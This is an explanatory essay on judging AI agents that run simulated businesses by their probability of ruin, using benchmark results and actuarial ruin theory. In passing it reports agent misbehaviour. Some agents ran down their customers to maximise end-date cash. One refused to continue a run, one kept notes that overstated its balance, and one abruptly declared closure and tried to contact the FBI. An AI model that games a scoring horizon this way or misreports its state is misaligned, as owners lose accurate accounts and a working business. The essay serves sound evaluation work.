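# Measuring the probability of ruin, rather than average performance, for AI agents that run operations over long periods

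## What ruin is and how an average can hide it

Ruin is an event after which an operation cannot continue. For a shop or a small company, it usually means running out of cash. The ruin probability is the chance of ruin before a stated date, given a stated starting amount of money. Actuaries have studied it since 1903, when Filip Lundberg modelled how an insurer's reserves could run out. It now matters for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to act with little supervision, because some of them run businesses, but benchmarks usually rank these agents by their average result.

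In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in business settings, a language model runs a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It finds wholesalers, haggles with them by e-mail, stocks the machine, sets prices, pays a $2 daily fee and deals with customers who want refunds. Each day begins with the cash and stock left from the day before, so a bad order in March still leaves the model with unsold cans and less money in April. In a test made of separate questions, mistakes don't carry over like this. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up and run real businesses. Fifteen of these businesses had made twelve sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503 overall.

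### The basic terms

A run is one complete trial of an agent. The horizon is the period over which the evaluator judges the agent, and the starting capital is the money the agent has at the beginning, which absorbs losses. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), where an agent manages a fictional software company, the starting capital is $1 million, the horizon is 500 days, and ruin occurs when cash falls below zero.

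The other terms describe what happens over many runs. Suppose an agent runs a small shop 100 times, each time with $5,000 and a horizon of 12 months, and three of the runs end in ruin.

- The ruin probability is about 3%. Without a horizon it becomes the "ultimate" ruin probability, which can only be the same or higher.
- The survival curve is the share of runs not yet ruined, plotted against time. If two of the three ruins came in the first six months, the curve stands at 98% after month six and ends at 97%.
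- The hazard is the chance of ruin in the next period for an agent that has survived so far. If one of the 98 surviving shops fails in month seven, the hazard for that month is 1 in 98, or about 1%.
- A quantile is the value that a stated share of outcomes do not exceed. If the fifth-worst shop finishes with $2,000, the 5% quantile of final cash is $2,000.
- The tail is the worst few per cent of outcomes, here the five worst shops.
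- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a stated worst share of runs. If the three ruined shops finish with nothing and the next two with $1,000 and $2,000, the 5% CVaR is $600.

The last two measures can move separately. If each ruined shop also leaves $4,000 of unpaid bills, the CVaR drops to minus $1,800 while the quantile stays at $2,000, because the quantile only marks where the tail begins.

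### Why ruin is not just a bad result

Losing money is common and often survivable. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), 145 of 216 simulated firms ended with a loss, but only 16 went bankrupt. The other loss-making firms could have kept operating.

Ruin is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, which a process can enter but never leave. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, depict it as a barrier that ends the process "regardless of its future potential". The cost of ruin therefore includes everything the agent would have earned afterwards. For example, an agent might earn $1,000 a month and have a 3% chance each month of a disaster. If the disaster wipes out only that month's earnings, the agent can expect to earn $23,280 over two years. If the disaster closes the business for good,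 the agent can expect about $16,800. The monthly risk is the same in both cases, and the difference of about $6,500 is the expected earnings lost in the months after the business closes.

Absorption also makes small risks pile up. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in ten thousand risk, which looks reasonable every time someone takes it. An agent that makes 30 decisions a day, each with that chance of being fatal, has about a 67% chance of ruin within a year. (This assumes that the risks are independent and that the agent doesn't become more careful.)

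Some ways of calculating a score can hide ruin. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) uses a simulated lending company that runs for up to 132 months, and notes that a run ending in bankruptcy can still have a positive time-averaged score. It therefore also reports the share of runs that reach months 32, 59, 112 and 132, which gives four points on a survival curve.

### Two agents and a test that is too short

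Agent A earns $1,000 in each month it survives and has a 3% monthly chance of ruin. Agent B earns $800 and has a 0.3% chance. An agent earns nothing in the month it is ruined or in any later month. Neither agent reinvests its earnings. When agents do reinvest, compound growth creates a further problem, which the Kelly rule for sizing bets addresses.

An agent with monthly earnings *m* and hazard *h* earns *m* in month *k* only if it has survived *k* months, and the chance of that is (1 − *h*)^*k*. Adding up the months gives the expected total over *n* months:

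*m*(1 − *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*] / *h*

| Horizon | Expected earnings, A | Expected earnings, B | Survival, A | Survival, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2,800 | $2,400 | 91% | 99% |
| 12 months | $9,900 | $9,400 | 69% | 96% |
| 24 months | $16,800 | $18,500 | 48% | 93% |
| 60 months | $27,100 | $43,900 | 16% | 84% |

A is ahead at 12 months but well behind at 24. From the ninth month on, B has higher expected earnings each month because so many of A's businesses have closed by then. B's running total passes A's in month 16.

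An evaluator who tests both agents for a year and then deploys the one with the higher mean for two years has therefore picked the wrong agent. This is true even if the evaluator doesn't mind risk, because B has the higher two-year mean. More 12-month runs would only confirm A's lead, since A's mean over 12 months really is higher. The 12-month mean doesn't account for whether the business is still open in month 13.

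The same gap exists in benchmarks that handle bankruptcy carefully. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) keeps bankrupt runs in the average, which is clearly right, because dropping them would make reckless agents look better than they are. But an average of year-end assets reflects only the earnings a bankrupt agent missed that year.

An obvious fix is to record when each ruin occurs, estimate the hazard and project it forward. How well this works depends on how the hazard changes over time. If the hazard is constant, the survival curve falls exponentially and doubling the horizon squares the survival probability, so A's 69% at 12 months becomes 48% at 24. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this pattern fitted agents' success on software and research tasks roughly as well as a more complicated curve. However, those results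 concerned failures at tasks of different lengths, not bankruptcies. In 2026 Ord instead concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

Even that may be an artefact. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce exactly the curve that others had read as a falling hazard. Similarly, if half of a group of shops are in hard locations with a 5% monthly hazard and half are in easy ones with 1%, the hazard across all the surviving shops starts at 3% and falls to about 2.1% by month 24. No shop has become safer; the overall hazard falls because the shops in hard locations tend to fail sooner. Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly, because the agreement between runs provides information that the single curve lacks, as long as the runs are independent. For someone testing a business agent, this suggests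 keeping results from different settings separate and being wary of projections far beyond the longest run.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments against using average performance as the measure tend to mix three claims: that short tests give poor estimates of long-run means, that a mean doesn't show the spread of outcomes, and that some owners should accept a lower mean to get a lower probability of ruin. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept any one without the others.

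Short tests can give a wrong estimate of an agent's long-run mean, as the arithmetic for the two agents shows. A longer test or a sound projection corrects this, and the goal is still to maximise the mean. If the job lasts only 12 months, such as running a stall for one season, A has the higher mean and the 12-month test was the right one.

A mean hides the spread of outcomes at every horizon. Agent A's mean earnings over 12 months are about $9,900, but no run earns that amount. About 69% of its runs earn $12,000, and the rest average about $5,100. The 5% CVaR of 12-month earnings is about $400 for A and $5,900 for B, a far wider gap than the one between their means. A quantile can also miss ruin. B's 5% quantile is $9,600, a full year's earnings, because its 12-month ruin probability is only 3.5%, so every ruined run falls below the cutoff.

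Averages have also hidden bad runs in real tests. In the first version of the vending machine test, which Backlund and Petersson ran in early 2025 (*Vending-Bench*), the leading model averaged a net worth of $2,218 over five runs, but its worst run finished at $476, below the $500 it began with. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 had the third-highest mean of eighteen models although two of its five runs went bankrupt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine once averaged. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) goes further and argues that when losses have a long tail, the tail is what matters and the mean does not summarise it. This seems too strong for a shop, whose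 owner presumably cares about profit as well.

Knowing the spread of possible outcomes isn't enough to decide which option to choose. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin flips, one that wins 10 or loses 1, and one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5. Most people would find them very different, but someone who is strictly neutral about risk would have no preference between them, even knowing how much their spreads differ.

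### Who bears the loss

Whether to accept a lower mean for a lower ruin probability is a value judgement that depends on who bears the loss. Over 12 months, choosing B over A costs about $480 in expected earnings and cuts the ruin probability from 31% to 3.5%. Dividing the $480 by the reduction in probability shows that B is the better choice for anyone to whom ruin would cost more than about $1,800 on top of the earnings lost through ruin. It would easily cost a family living off the shop more than that. It might not for an owner of many agents whose ruins are unrelated, and the mean is a reasonable guide for that owner because good and bad runs largely offset each other.

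A strategy that maximises an owner's expected income can still ruin the business, even with no fixed time horizon. In 1957 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked how an insurer should pay dividends to maximise their expected value up to the moment of ruin, with later payments discounted. In the simpler cases the answer is to pay out everything above a fixed level. *A Perturbation Approach to Optimal Investment, Liability Ratio, and Dividend Strategies* (Jin, Xu and Zou, 2020) notes that the probability of ruin under the optimal strategy is 1, so shareholders get the highest expected value from a company that is certain to fail. Whether this is a flaw surely depends on whether one is a shareholder or a policyholder. Stefan Thonhauser and Hansjörg Albrecher regarded it as one, and in 2007 they added a penalty that is larger the sooner ruin comes.

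The owner's average can also leave out losses that ruin causes to creditors. Suppose that each ruin leaves suppliers with $20,000 of unpaid bills that the owner does not have to cover. The owner's expected earnings over 12 months are still $9,900 with A and $9,400 with B. Subtracting the suppliers' expected losses reduces these totals to about $3,800 and $8,700. B then has the higher mean, even without any adjustment for risk aversion.

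Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate the people it harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats this as the standard distortion that compulsory insurance can help correct. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that, without a correction, firms that deploy agents will cut their spending on checking them toward zero as their liability approaches zero, keeping the gains while others bear the tail risk. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, not from observing actual firms, but the incentive is the same as in the sum above.

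Taleb and colleagues argue that when harm is systemic and irreversible, ruin must be avoided whatever the sacrifice, and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. They treat individual risks differently. A gambler who loses everything can earn more money and play again, and they leave the decision to "bet the farm" largely to the individual's preferences. The bankruptcy of a vending machine is closer to the gambler's loss. An agent that runs a hospital's supply chain is harder to classify, because its ruin would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

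## Defining ruin and setting up the runs

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has run two kinds of simulated business. In *Vending-Bench 2* it finished the year with $9,619 on average, and the published spread implies that none of its five runs ended with an empty account. In *CEO-Bench* it went bankrupt in two runs out of three. A ruin probability describes an agent in a particular setting, most of which the evaluator chooses. The main choices are the ruin line (the condition that counts as ruin), the horizon, the starting capital, how to treat the agent's own computing costs, what to record each day, and what to vary between runs.

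Three other simulations from 2026 differ in these choices. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a startup with eight employees that earns money by completing contracts. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket with 96 products, based on real grocery records. *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has three settings: a shop, freelance work and an online content platform.

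| Simulation | Starting capital | Horizon | A run ends early when | Runs per model | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench (2025) | $500 | 2,000 messages | the daily fee goes unpaid for 10 days in a row | 5 | mean net worth |
| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | 1 year | the daily fee goes unpaid for more than 10 days in a row | 5 | mean bank balance |
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | 500 days | cash falls below zero | 3 | final cash of the best run |
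| YC-Bench | $200,000 | 1 year | funds fall below zero | 3 | mean final funds |
| RetailBench | 30,000 | 180 days | funds stay negative for 10 days in a row (the rule given for its reference policy) | best of up to three agent designs | results of the best run |

### The ruin line

The simplest rule ends a run when cash falls below zero. In CEO-Bench, a single dip below zero ends the run, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. This rule is easy to check and suits a company that cannot borrow, but it closes businesses that a real owner would keep open. Suppose a shop has $300 in the bank, owes a supplier $400 on Monday and will receive $600 in card payments on Thursday. The shop fails on Monday under this rule, but with a few days' grace it would have $500 by the weekend.

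Vending-Bench 2 and RetailBench both allow about ten days. Even with that allowance, a business can fail while it still has assets. RetailBench's net worth counts stock and undelivered orders as well as cash, and three of the five shops that closed early had a positive net worth, between roughly 790 and 1,180. They had apparently run out of cash while holding stock worth more than their overdraft. They would have continued operating under a ruin threshold based on net worth.

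Ruin can also be defined as the point when sales stop for good. Backlund and Petersson recorded when this happened in the original Vending-Bench. Their leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept selling for 102 days on average, or 82% of the run, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 35 days, or 44%. One Sonnet run lasted only about 18 simulated days. The model tried to stock the machine before its orders had arrived, announced that the business was closing, and then tried to contact the FBI because the $2 daily fee kept leaving the account. This wasn't ruin under the unpaid-fee rule, because there was still money to pay the fee, but it probably was in the ordinary sense of the word, unless somebody was going to step in and restart the agent.

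A sales rule is hard to apply because nobody knows that sales have stopped for good until much later, and a seasonal business has quiet weeks anyway. Hu and colleagues combine the two conditions, so their shop fails only if it has no cash and has sold nothing for a set number of days. This protects a shop that is out of cash but still selling. However, an agent that gives up with money in the bank never fails. In their other two settings, ruin need not involve money. The freelancer can also fail by running out of energy or reaching a stress limit, and the platform fails when its daily users drop below a floor.

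Ruin is best defined as whatever would stop the operation in real use, such as a missed payroll or a lost lease. An evaluator who is unsure which rule to use can run the simulator under the most lenient plausible one and apply stricter ones to the records afterwards. Starting with a strict rule doesn't allow this, because if a run ends at the first negative balance, the evaluator can't tell whether the business would have recovered. An agent may behave differently depending on the rule in its instructions, so the instructions should state the rule that will apply in real use.

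### The horizon

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three runs in CEO-Bench, and survived for an average of 461.7 days. Since the other two runs reached day 500, the bankruptcy must have come at around day 385. If the test had stopped after a year, the same three runs would have shown no bankruptcies. The same goes for Claude Sonnet 5, whose only bankruptcy came at around day 412. (Either model might have acted differently if it had expected a one-year test.)

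An agent can also reach the horizon with little money left. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, survived all three runs, but its best run ended with $43,598 of the original $1 million. At its average rate of loss, that would have lasted another 23 days. It may well have cut its spending by then, so the money could have lasted longer, but three runs without a bankruptcy are little evidence of what would have happened by day 600.

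A known end date can also encourage an agent to run down the business. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the bank balance on the last day and says so in its instructions, so it makes sense to sell off the stock as the end approaches. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run gradually reduced its customer base to zero by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's best run had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. Both finished with more cash than they started with. This strategy is good if the company closes on day 500, but terrible if it has to keep operating. A cash-based ruin line doesn't detect the problem, because a company with $11.3 million is nowhere near zero even if it has no customers.

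For a business that is supposed to continue, the evaluator could withhold the end date from the agent or run the simulation for some months past the scoring date. Valuing the remaining stock and customers would also help, though the valuation would be open to dispute.

A very short horizon is a poor way to save money. In a 50-day version of CEO-Bench, no model finished above its starting balance. In the full simulation, spending on research and growth can take weeks to pay off, so a short test includes the costs but ends before the returns arrive. It also misses late bankruptcies like Fable 5's.

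The horizon should also be a length of time. The original Vending-Bench instead stopped each run after 2,000 messages, so an agent that sent more messages per day got through fewer days and had less time to fail. The longest run reached day 222. The message limit kept computing costs down but makes survival hard to compare between models.

### Starting capital

A useful check is to calculate how long an agent would last if it did nothing. In Vending-Bench 2, $500 covers the $2 daily fee for 250 days, so an idle agent's business would close around day 261.

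In RetailBench, the same calculation shows that an agent that never trades would keep the shop open for about 60 days. The shop starts with 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent, so the money lasts 50 days, and a grace period adds ten more. Zhang and colleagues report that four of their seven models lasted between 58 and 73 days in their longest-surviving runs. These agents sold goods, but they kept the shop open for about as long as they would have without trading.

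In YC-Bench the main fixed cost is payroll. At the midpoints of the salary ranges, eight employees cost about $47,000 a month, so the starting capital of $200,000 covers a little over four months. Measuring starting capital by how long it covers fixed costs makes it comparable across simulations. The vending machine has enough for about 250 days and the supermarket for about 50. Judged by dollar amounts alone, the startup would seem by far the safest of the three.

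The obvious starting amount to test is the one the owner plans to provide. A few runs with less money are also useful, because a weakness that rarely matters at the planned amount may show up quickly when the agent has half as much. Runs at a single starting amount also can't show whether more money would prevent failure or only delay it, as it would for an agent that loses money steadily.

### The agent's own computing costs

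A real business has to pay for the model that runs it. Benchmarks tend to report this cost alongside the score. CEO-Bench lists $265 for Claude Fable 5's best run and $348 for Claude Opus 4.8's. These amounts are too small to affect the survival of a business that starts with $1 million.

Token costs could matter a lot for a vending machine. Andon Labs says that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) in a year-long run. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that would cost $600 to $1,000, which is more than the starting capital. The daily cost would be $1.64 to $2.74, about as much as the fee for the machine's location. The leading models could easily afford this, but it would roughly double a weak model's fixed costs.

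Prices change quickly, so a result that includes these costs will soon be out of date, but leaving them out treats expensive and cheap agents as equals. In YC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and cost about $86 per run. GLM-5, an open model from Zhipu AI, averaged $1.21 million and cost $7.62 per run.

If an evaluator records token use every day, anyone can later subtract its cost at current prices and see which runs would have dropped below a zero balance. The result is approximate, because an agent that knew it was paying for tokens might have thought less or checked its work less often. Where the token cost is large compared with the cash available, it seems better to charge the agent during the run.

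### What to record each day

At a minimum, the daily record should contain cash, unpaid bills, money that customers owe, the value of stock, orders in transit, sales and computing costs. Unlike the final balance alone, these figures let an evaluator draw a survival curve, move the ruin line and see how close the surviving runs came to failing.

The figures should come from the simulator's accounts, not the agent's notes. In one YC-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6's notes still listed $152,000 when the balance had fallen to minus $3,000. The notes are still worth keeping because they help explain failures. Grok 4.20 correctly wrote in its notes that the company had a month of money left. With six days left, it accepted a job from a client whose jobs had never succeeded. An agent that misses the danger needs better information, but that would not have helped Grok, which had already identified the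 danger.

CEO-Bench also asked each agent every week to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, the forecasts of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had much smaller errors than those of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, all of which later went bankrupt in every run. This comparison covers only five models, and the better forecasters were also better at most other things. Still, forecasts are easy to collect and might give an early warning of ruin.

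The record must also include the reason each run ended. Hu and colleagues use one formula for "fail" that covers both reaching the last day and going broke, so an analyst has to separate the two before counting ruins. Other runs end for reasons unrelated to the business. In CEO-Bench results published in June 2026, one Claude Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and the other two sometimes fell back on Claude Opus 4.8 after a refusal.

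Statisticians call a run like the first one censored, because the agent survived up to a certain day and what would have happened next is unknown. Counting it as a bankruptcy makes the agent look too risky, and counting it as a full survival makes it look too safe. In the runs with fallbacks, two models made the decisions. Testing them together is right if the real deployment would use the same fallback, as long as the results are labeled as coming from both models.

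### What changes from run to run

Two runs can differ because the simulator generates different events, which depend on the seed, or because the model makes different choices in the same situation. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the second source of variation, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

CEO-Bench used seed 42 for all three runs of every model. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. Because the runs shared a seed, a bad market is unlikely to explain the bankruptcies. The model's own variation was enough to produce both outcomes, although its early choices may also have changed which later events it met. We can't tell from these runs how the model would do in a market with different shocks.

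YC-Bench used three seeds with one run on each. This covers more conditions, but if one run fails and another succeeds, either the seed or the model could be responsible. YC-Bench reports that the differences between models were consistent across seeds, which gives some confidence in the ranking but doesn't show how much of each model's bankruptcy risk comes from the market.

With a fixed budget of runs, the choice between more seeds and more repeats has a fairly clear answer. Suppose an evaluator uses *S* seeds with *R* runs on each, and *p* is the agent's ruin probability on a given seed. The variance of the estimated overall ruin probability is

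*V* / *S* + *W* / (*S* × *R*)

where *V* is the variance of *p* across seeds and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Extra repeats shrink only the second term. Say that half of all seeds produce calm markets, where the agent has a 10% chance of ruin, and half produce harsh ones, where it has a 50% chance. The overall ruin probability is 30%, *V* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.17.

| Design with 30 runs | Typical error in the estimate |
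|---|---|
| 30 seeds, 1 run each | 8 percentage points |
| 10 seeds, 3 runs each | 10 percentage points |
| 1 seed, 30 runs | 21 percentage points |

Thirty runs on one seed give a good estimate of the probability of ruin in that market, which is either 10% or 50%, but a poor estimate of the agent's overall probability of ruin. Using a new seed for every run is best if only the overall probability matters. Ten seeds with three runs each would be a reasonable default, because they are only slightly less accurate and also show whether failures cluster on particular seeds. When comparing agents, the evaluator should give them all the same seeds so that no agent does better because it got an easier market.

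The software around the model should stay fixed across runs. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 did worse inside Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse inside Codex, than in the benchmark's own minimal set-up. The agents took far fewer turns per simulated day in these coding tools, which come from the models' developers. Memory settings also affect results. When He and colleagues let models see their last 30 turns rather than 20, GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds rose by 123%, while GPT-5.4 completed over 60% fewer tasks. A ruin probability therefore applies to the model together with its software, and changing either one requires new runs.

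### What a mean and its spread reveal

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the latest Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, which gives a ± figure after each mean without defining it. The shaded bands on the charts in the original Vending-Bench paper show one standard deviation, a measure of how far individual runs typically fall from the mean, and the leaderboard's figures may do the same. They could also be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in the mean and, for five runs, are smaller by a factor of about 2.2.

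| Model | Mean balance | ± as printed | Standard deviation, if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | $2,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | $4,680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 | $2,640 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 | $2,990 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 | $3,590 |

The difference matters for judging bad runs, because a Claude Opus 5 run two standard deviations below the mean would end with about $7,000 on the first reading and $1,800 on the second.

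Under both readings, though, the figures rule out bankruptcy in all 50 runs by the top ten models. If one of a model's five runs ends at zero, the other four must average 1.25 times the mean, so the standard deviation is at least 50% of the mean and the standard error at least 22%. The largest ± figure in the top ten is 19% of its mean. This is encouraging, although Epoch AI, a research group, reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

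This method only works when the spread is small. In EcoGym's shop, Gemini 3 Flash had a mean net worth of 5,675 and a standard deviation of 4,127, so a run could easily have failed. A count of bankruptcies would be much better and is easy to report.

He and colleagues report that 14 of their 36 runs ended in bankruptcy, nearly half of them because of clients whose jobs were almost impossible to finish. Kimi K2.5 ended with more money on average than Gemini 3 Flash, even though it went bankrupt in one of its three runs and Gemini never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $103,000 but went bankrupt in two of its three runs, so the surviving run must have ended with around $310,000, and none of the three finished near the mean.

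Hu and colleagues found that no model led in all three of their settings. GPT-5 Mini, for example, came last in the shop and first as a freelancer. They averaged five runs for the shop and used only one for each of the other settings, where trials with a few models had given fairly stable results. One run may be enough to compare typical earnings in such a setting, but estimating the probability of ruin takes far more, because ruin can be rare even when most runs look alike.

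The original Vending-Bench also reported each model's worst run. A minimum draws attention to failures, but it tends to fall as the number of runs rises. The human minimum in that study was $844, well above any model's, but it came from one person's single run, while most models had five runs.

### The trouble with the best run

CEO-Bench ranks models by their best run. If at least one of the three runs survives, it takes the one with the most cash, and if none does, it takes the one that lasted longest. Its full table also gives the number of bankruptcies. These are some of the 16 models:

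| Model | Bankrupt runs | Best run's final cash | Mean survival, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08 million | 500 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 of 3 | $0.04 million | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million | 401 |
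| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | $0 | 36 |
| Rule-based baseline | not given | $15.8 million | not given |

Across all 16 models, 25 of the 48 runs (52%) ended in bankruptcy. When only each model's best run is counted, four of 16 (25%) did. Reporting only the best runs therefore leaves out 21 of the 25 bankruptcies, which a measure of ruin has to include.

Averaging all runs, with bankrupt runs counted as zero, also changes how the leading models compare. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run is about 10% behind Claude Fable 5's, but the gap between their means could be as large as 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol's mean is $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5's mean is between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, because its second surviving run made between nothing and $12.6 million.

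Comparing agents by their best run becomes more misleading as the number of runs grows, because each run gives a risky agent another chance to succeed. An agent that goes bankrupt half the time has an 87.5% chance of surviving at least once in three runs and a 99.9% chance in ten. For example, if a steady agent always makes $3 million and a risky one makes $10 million a quarter of the time and otherwise goes bankrupt, the risky agent has the lower mean, at $2.5 million. But its best run beats the steady agent's 58% of the time with three runs each and 94% of the time with ten.

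A model's best result can also change a lot between rounds of testing. In CEO-Bench's June 2026 results, GPT-5.5 was one of three models whose best run finished above $1 million. In the later table, its best run finished with $33,260. Chance or changes to the simulator could explain the difference.

CEO-Bench publishes the bankruptcy counts and all three cash curves for each model, so a reader can correct for the headline result. For each model, RetailBench's main table includes only the longest-surviving run from up to three agent designs, with ties broken by net worth and then sales. GPT-5.5 was run with only one design because of its cost, so the other models may have had more chances at a good result. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the selected runs show the strongest behaviour they observed, not the average.

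Selecting each model's longest run still gives information about the models that did badly. If a model's longest run ended on day 60, all its other runs ended by then too. Five of the seven models failed to reach day 180 even in their longest run, which is strong evidence of a high ruin probability in that shop. The two that reached it, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, finished with net worths of 24,351 and 10,121, both below the starting 30,000. It is unclear how often these two would survive, because a model with one good run could have failed in many others.

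A good best run does show that the agent can succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol can build an $11 million company in this market, whereas Kimi K2.6 never got close in three attempts. An owner might be able to make GPT-5.6 Sol safer with spending limits or human checks, but those wouldn't make Kimi K2.6 profitable. The best run is also the right measure when the concern is what an agent might be capable of, such as acquiring a lot of money without help.

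An owner could also use simulation to find a winning plan and then have the agent follow it in the real business, provided that the plan also works on seeds not used to choose it. The same condition applies to CEO-Bench's rule-based baseline, which uses no language model and made $15.8 million, more than any agent. CEO-Bench searched over many settings of the rules and reported the best one. The result shows that simple rules can do very well in this simulation, but without a bankruptcy count from fresh seeds, it doesn't show that they are safer than the agents.

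## Calculating ruin with the mathematics of insurance

Actuaries can't restart an insurance company a hundred times and count the failures, so they calculate its probability of ruin from individual losses, which happen much more often. The same approach can help with AI agents, because a year-long run contains at most one bankruptcy but may contain dozens of refunds, spoiled deliveries and unpaid invoices.

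The standard tool is the Cramér–Lundberg model, which grew out of Lundberg's 1903 work and became better known through the mathematician Harald Cramér in the 1930s. According to *Regulation and Ruin Theory*, most insurance practitioners and regulators have ruin theory in mind when they think about regulating insurers.

### The model

The model needs four numbers:

- *u*, the starting capital
- *c*, the steady income per day
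- λ, the average number of losses per day
- μ, the average size of a loss

Cash on day *t* is *u* + *ct* minus the losses so far, where *u* is the starting cash and *c* is the daily income. Ruin occurs the first time cash falls below zero. The model, as set out in *Minimizing ruin probability under dependencies for insurance pricing* (2021), assumes that income arrives at a fixed rate and that the business stays the same size. Losses occur at random times, at a constant average rate, and their sizes are independent draws from one distribution.

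For example, an agent might start with $500 and earn $5 a day after routine costs. It suffers one loss every ten days on average, and the mean loss is $40. Losses therefore cost an average of λμ = 0.1 × $40 = $4 a day, which leaves an average profit of $1 a day.

The business has a chance of lasting forever only if its income, *c*, is greater than its average losses, λμ. If the two are equal, ruin is certain eventually, whatever the starting capital. Actuaries measure the margin with the safety loading, θ = *c*/(λμ) − 1. For this agent θ is 0.25, so income exceeds average losses by 25%.

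### Lundberg's bound

Lundberg found a simple upper limit on the probability that ruin ever occurs:

ruin probability ≤ *e*^(−*Ru*)

*R* is the adjustment coefficient, the rate at which the limit falls as starting capital rises. It comes from following the quantity *e*^(−*R* × cash), which is small when the agent has plenty of cash, equals 1 when cash is zero, and exceeds 1 when cash is negative. Income pulls this quantity down at a rate of *cR*. A loss of size *X* multiplies it by *e*^(*RX*), so losses push it up at an average rate of λ(E[*e*^(*RX*)] − 1), where E stands for the average over all possible loss sizes. *R* is the positive number at which the two cancel:

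*cR* = λ(E[*e*^(*RX*)] − 1)

With this *R*, the average of the quantity over many runs stays at its starting value, *e*^(−*Ru*). If each run stops at the moment of ruin, every ruined run contributes at least 1 to the average, and every other run contributes something positive. The share of ruined runs therefore can't be larger than *e*^(−*Ru*), because those runs alone would push the average above its starting value.

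To calculate *R*, we need the distribution of loss sizes. The easiest case is the exponential distribution, in which small losses are common and the chance of a loss above a given size falls by the same proportion with every extra dollar. The equation then gives *R* = 1/μ − λ/*c*, which is 0.025 − 0.02 = 0.005 in the example. With $500, the bound is *e*^(−2.5), or 8.2%.

For exponential losses there is also an exact answer, which Chen (2024), in *M11 Ruin probability and reinsurance*, gives as:

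ruin probability = *e*^(−*Ru*) / (1 + θ)

The bound is too high because it treats a ruined agent as having exactly zero cash, when the loss that ruins it usually leaves it some way below zero. Correcting for that overshoot divides the 8.2% bound by 1.25, which gives 6.6%.

### How sensitive the answer is

The table applies the exact formula to the example and some variations on it.

| Starting capital | Daily income | Days between losses | Mean loss | Average daily profit | Ultimate ruin probability |
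|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5.00 | 10 | $40 | $1.00 | 6.6% |
| $1,000 | $5.00 | 10 | $40 | $1.00 | 0.5% |
| $450 | $5.00 | 10 | $40 | $1.00 | 8.4% |
| $500 | $4.50 | 10 | $40 | $0.50 | 22% |
| $500 | $5.00 | 9 | $40 | $0.56 | 22% |
| $500 | $5.00 | 10 | $45 | $0.50 | 30% |
| $500 | $5.00 | 10 | $50 | $0 | 100% |

Doubling the capital cuts the ruin probability by a factor of 12. But if the mean loss is $45 instead of $40, the probability rises to about 30%, even though the agent still makes a profit on average. The agent would then need about $1,180 in capital to bring the probability back to 6.6%.

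The probability of ruin is this sensitive because *R* is the difference between two close numbers. Raising the mean loss to $45 lowers the first number by only 11%, from 0.025 to 0.0222, but *R* falls by more than half. An agent with a wide margin is much less exposed to such errors. For a thin-margin business, a 10% error in estimating income or losses can make the estimated probability of ruin wrong by a factor of three or more. A 10% error in the starting capital would have little effect, and that is the only input nobody has to estimate.

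The bound depends on the spread of losses as well as their mean. If every loss were exactly $40, *R* would be about 0.0108 and the bound would drop from 8.2% to 0.5%. An evaluator who records only the average loss can't calculate the bound correctly.

### Ruin within a year and ruin ever

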